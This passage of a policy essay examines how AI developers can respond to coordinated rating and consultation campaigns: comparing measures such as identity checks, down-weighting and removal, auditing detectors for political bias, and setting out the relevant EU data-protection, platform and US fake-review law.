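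Wikipedia's guideline on canvassing mainly covers the organiser's conduct. The criteria are how many people an appeal reaches, whether its wording is neutral, whether the organiser picked the audience for its views, and whether the appeal was public. An editor may post a neutral notice about a debate on an open page, but may not secretly alert a list of allies.

This approach suits AI consultations best, because it leaves people free to hold and express any opinion. It would allow a newsletter to tell its readers about OpenAI's open call and ask for their views, but it would not allow the Digg Patriots' private mailing list. Developers must publish whatever rule they choose before enforcing it. Arena, for example, invites visitors to vote as often as they like, so it could hardly punish someone for voting often.

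### Testing each defence

A defensible measure responds to conduct instead of opinion, does no more than the harm justifies, and is the least intrusive option that works. The developer also has to explain it, allow appeals, and check whether it wrongly flags honest people on one side more often than on the other. None of the seven measures below meets all these conditions in every setting.

| Measure | Acceptable use | Unacceptable use |
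|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Confirming in a consultation that each rater is a different person | Demanding names for casual chatbot ratings |
| Device tracking | Finding accounts with one operator, using limited data that the developer soon deletes | Treating a shared network as proof of organising |
| Inferring political views | Auditing errors among volunteers who consent | Deciding whom to penalise |
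| Silent down-weighting | None, but a published rule for everyone is fine | Hidden penalties on individuals |
| Merging votes | Factual questions, or identical letters with the number of signatories kept | Measuring how many people want something |
| Removal | Forged or automated ratings, with notice and appeal | Sincere ratings that broke no published rule |
| Public disclosure | Describing the campaign and its organiser | Naming ordinary members |

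Identity checks would have stopped most of the FCC forgeries without screening anyone's opinions. They would not stop 700 real volunteers, and they shut out people who have no documents or can't safely give their names. The least intrusive version confirms that each rater is a different person without telling the developer who they are. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, takes a similar approach to checks that use faces or fingerprints. It gives preference to other methods where possible and would keep the biometric data under the person's own control.

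The objection to silently down-weighting feedback is that people can't appeal against a penalty they don't know about. A developer under attack may need to delay notifying the affected people for a few days so that the campaign's operator doesn't change tactics, but it can still tell them afterwards.

Removing feedback requires the strongest evidence. A high detector score shouldn't be enough on its own, because it could be a false positive. An impossible path through a consultation form is better grounds because it concerns a particular submission. Appeals also need to finish before training starts, because adding a rating's effect to a finished model is harder than putting the rating back into a dataset.

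Nobody can prove that they didn't coordinate, so a fair appeal can't require that proof. The developer should disclose the evidence it relied on, such as close matches with 40 other accounts, and let the rater offer another explanation. If the explanation is plausible and the developer has no further evidence, the rating should count.

Public disclosure lets opponents respond to a campaign and warns other developers. But publishing a list of members would expose their political views, and some people might be listed by mistake. The organiser should also have a chance to reply before publication.

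Testing whether a detector wrongly flags one political side more often than the other takes many honest volunteers. If a developer tests 300 from each side and the detector flags three on one side and six on the other, chance could easily explain the difference. If the developer tests 3,000 from each side and the detector flags 30 and 60, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the detector is probably biased. Comparing the total number of flags on each side wouldn't show whether the detector is biased, because one side may have run more campaigns.

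This audit conflicts with the aim of not inferring anyone's politics, because the developer has to know which side the volunteers are on. The developer can ask them directly, with their explicit consent, and keep their answers from the staff who impose penalties. A viewpoint model like the one in Community Notes is harder to justify. It can be acceptable for scoring notes, but a developer shouldn't penalise anyone for their estimated viewpoint.

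### EU law on political data and automated decisions

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from processing data that reveal political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, data that the person has manifestly made public, and a substantial public interest with a basis in law. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that the prohibition applies even if the information is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it. Article 9 therefore probably covers a viewpoint factor that places identifiable people on a left–right scale, even if the developer never labels the scale. It probably also covers a list of raters suspected of belonging to a union that organised a campaign.

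Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can make such a decision if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. It must then provide safeguards, which may include the right to human intervention, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*. A decision that uses special categories of data, such as political opinions, requires explicit consent or a substantial public interest, according to the compliance site GDPRWise.

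Dropping one thumbs-down from a training set is unlikely to affect anyone significantly, but closing a paid annotator's account could cost them their income. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 of the GDPR to Uber's closure of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, because it found human involvement had been little more than symbolic. An AI company therefore can't avoid the article by having an employee approve every flag without reviewing it.

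Annotators on crowd-work platforms may have further protection under the EU's Platform Work Directive. Where it applies, platforms can't use automated systems to infer workers' political opinions or union membership, and a human has to make any decision to close an account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

The EU is still negotiating changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus, so the existing Articles 9 and 22 still apply. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, negotiations between the institutions can begin once the European Parliament agrees on a position. The Council wants to keep the current definition of personal data.

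*Assessment of the first draft* (2026), written in March by the digital rights group EDRi, welcomed the Council's apparent removal of a change to the structure of Article 22. *AI* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, objects that the October text would make the use of personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful. If that is correct, companies would find it easier to justify training on ratings, but Article 9 would still require a separate exception for political data. The May draft had such an exception for sensitive data that end up in AI training incidentally. It didn't cover sensitive data that a company needs for its purpose, so it would not have helped a developer who deliberately estimates raters' politics. The October wording may differ.

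### Duties to give reasons and hear complaints

The EU's Digital Services Act, fully applicable since February 2024, gives people rights when an online service restricts their content or accounts. Article 17 requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to give reasons when they remove or demote a user's content or suspend their account because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. Article 20 requires online platforms, which also make users' content available to the public, to provide a free complaint system. People have at least six months to complain, and platforms can't use software alone to decide complaints. Small companies are generally exempt from Article 20.

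Article 16 also requires hosting services to let anyone report illegal content, but this is little help against rating campaigns because organising one isn't generally illegal.

These duties cover only some AI feedback. X is an online platform, so a Community Notes contributor suspended for breaking its rules would have a good claim to reasons and a complaint procedure. The claim would be weaker if X only left the contributor's rating out of a note's score, because X would not have hidden anything the contributor had published. A thumbs-down in a private chat is not visible to the public, so a developer can probably ignore it without triggering either duty. If the developer closed the user's account, whether the duties apply might depend on whether the chatbot counts as a hosting service, which is less clear. A consultation form is unlikely to count as an online platform unless the company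 publishes the responses.

### The US rule on fake reviews

In the United States, the closest legal rule is the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024). It bars businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, used the product or had the experience described, and from paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025) gives the maximum penalty as $53,088 per violation.

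Enforcement began only recently. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) describes a proposed settlement in April with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement marketed as helping children grow taller. The FTC alleged that the makers offered incentives for five-star reviews and had employees post fake ones. In May the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, accusing it of inventing local repair businesses and posting fake reviews of them.

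Most AI feedback falls outside the rule, which defines a consumer review as an evaluation of a product, service or business published on a site that receives and displays such evaluations. A private thumbs-down is not published, and a response to a consultation on a chatbot's rules is hardly a product review. A vote on Arena is a closer case because it evaluates a commercial product, but the site mainly displays rankings calculated from the votes. If a court treated votes as reviews, an AI company that paid people to vote for its model would be at risk, but unpaid volunteers who voted honestly for a cause would not.

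The rule's section on suppressing reviews offers a useful standard for AI companies that publish the results of a consultation. A business can't claim that the reviews it displays are most or all of those it received if it has hidden some for being negative. It can leave out reviews that it reasonably believes are fake, or that fail criteria it applies equally to praise and criticism.

### How much to publish

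Explaining a detector makes it easier to evade. If a developer announces that it flags accounts that submit matching ratings within ten minutes of each other, people running multiple fake accounts will space their ratings further apart. But if the rule is secret, raters can't knowingly follow it and outsiders can't check it.

Publishing rules is less risky when the target is a sincere campaign. Many organisers would probably obey a rule that allowed public appeals but prohibited secret marking guides, whereas a Sybil operator would use the rule only to avoid being caught. A developer can publish the conduct it prohibits, the data it uses, the possible penalties, its measured error rates and the way to appeal, while keeping exact thresholds and time windows secret. It can usually release those too once a consultation has closed. Measures that don't rely on secrecy, such as random assignment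 and the Hugo Awards' elimination rule, can be public from the start.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar conflict in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a 2025 case about credit scores. It held that a person subject to an automated decision is entitled to an explanation of how the company used their data to reach it. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Most decisions about ratings aren't significant enough for this ruling to apply, but developers could use the same procedure with an outside auditor.

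### Who should judge

The developer often has an interest in the result. Suppose an authors' association asks its members to answer an AI company's consultation, and 5,000 of them tell the company to stop training on copyrighted books. The company could avoid an embarrassing result by classifying their responses as a coordinated campaign, and it would have little reason to look as closely at responses from 5,000 organised supporters.

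The company can limit this temptation by committing to its rules before the consultation opens and hiding the direction of the responses from the staff who review suspicious groups of accounts. A reviewer would know that 400 accounts had submitted the same unusual set of answers within an hour, but not whether those answers favoured the company. Blind review can't correct a detector that the company designed to catch its critics, so an outside auditor would also need access to the detector and the raw responses.

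Raters who lose an internal appeal should be able to take their case to an independent body. Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets users of online platforms take disputes about restrictions to certified bodies independent of the platform. Those bodies can't impose a binding decision, but a company that rejected their findings would have to defend doing so. AI companies could voluntarily accept a similar arrangement for consultations and paid annotators, though it would be disproportionate for single thumbs ratings.

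The company should also publish the result with and without the disputed responses. In the UK vaping consultation, removing them reversed the result.

A company can also reject a campaign's proposal without questioning how its supporters organised. Coyne thinks developers have a strong claim to decide matters such as a chatbot's tone, because the product and its reputation are theirs. A company that openly makes the decision itself remains responsible for the consequences. Coyne worries about companies that advertise independent or public judgment while keeping much of the control, because this can make them appear less responsible for harm than they are. A company would be doing this if it invited the public to decide and then dismissed its organised critics as manipulators.
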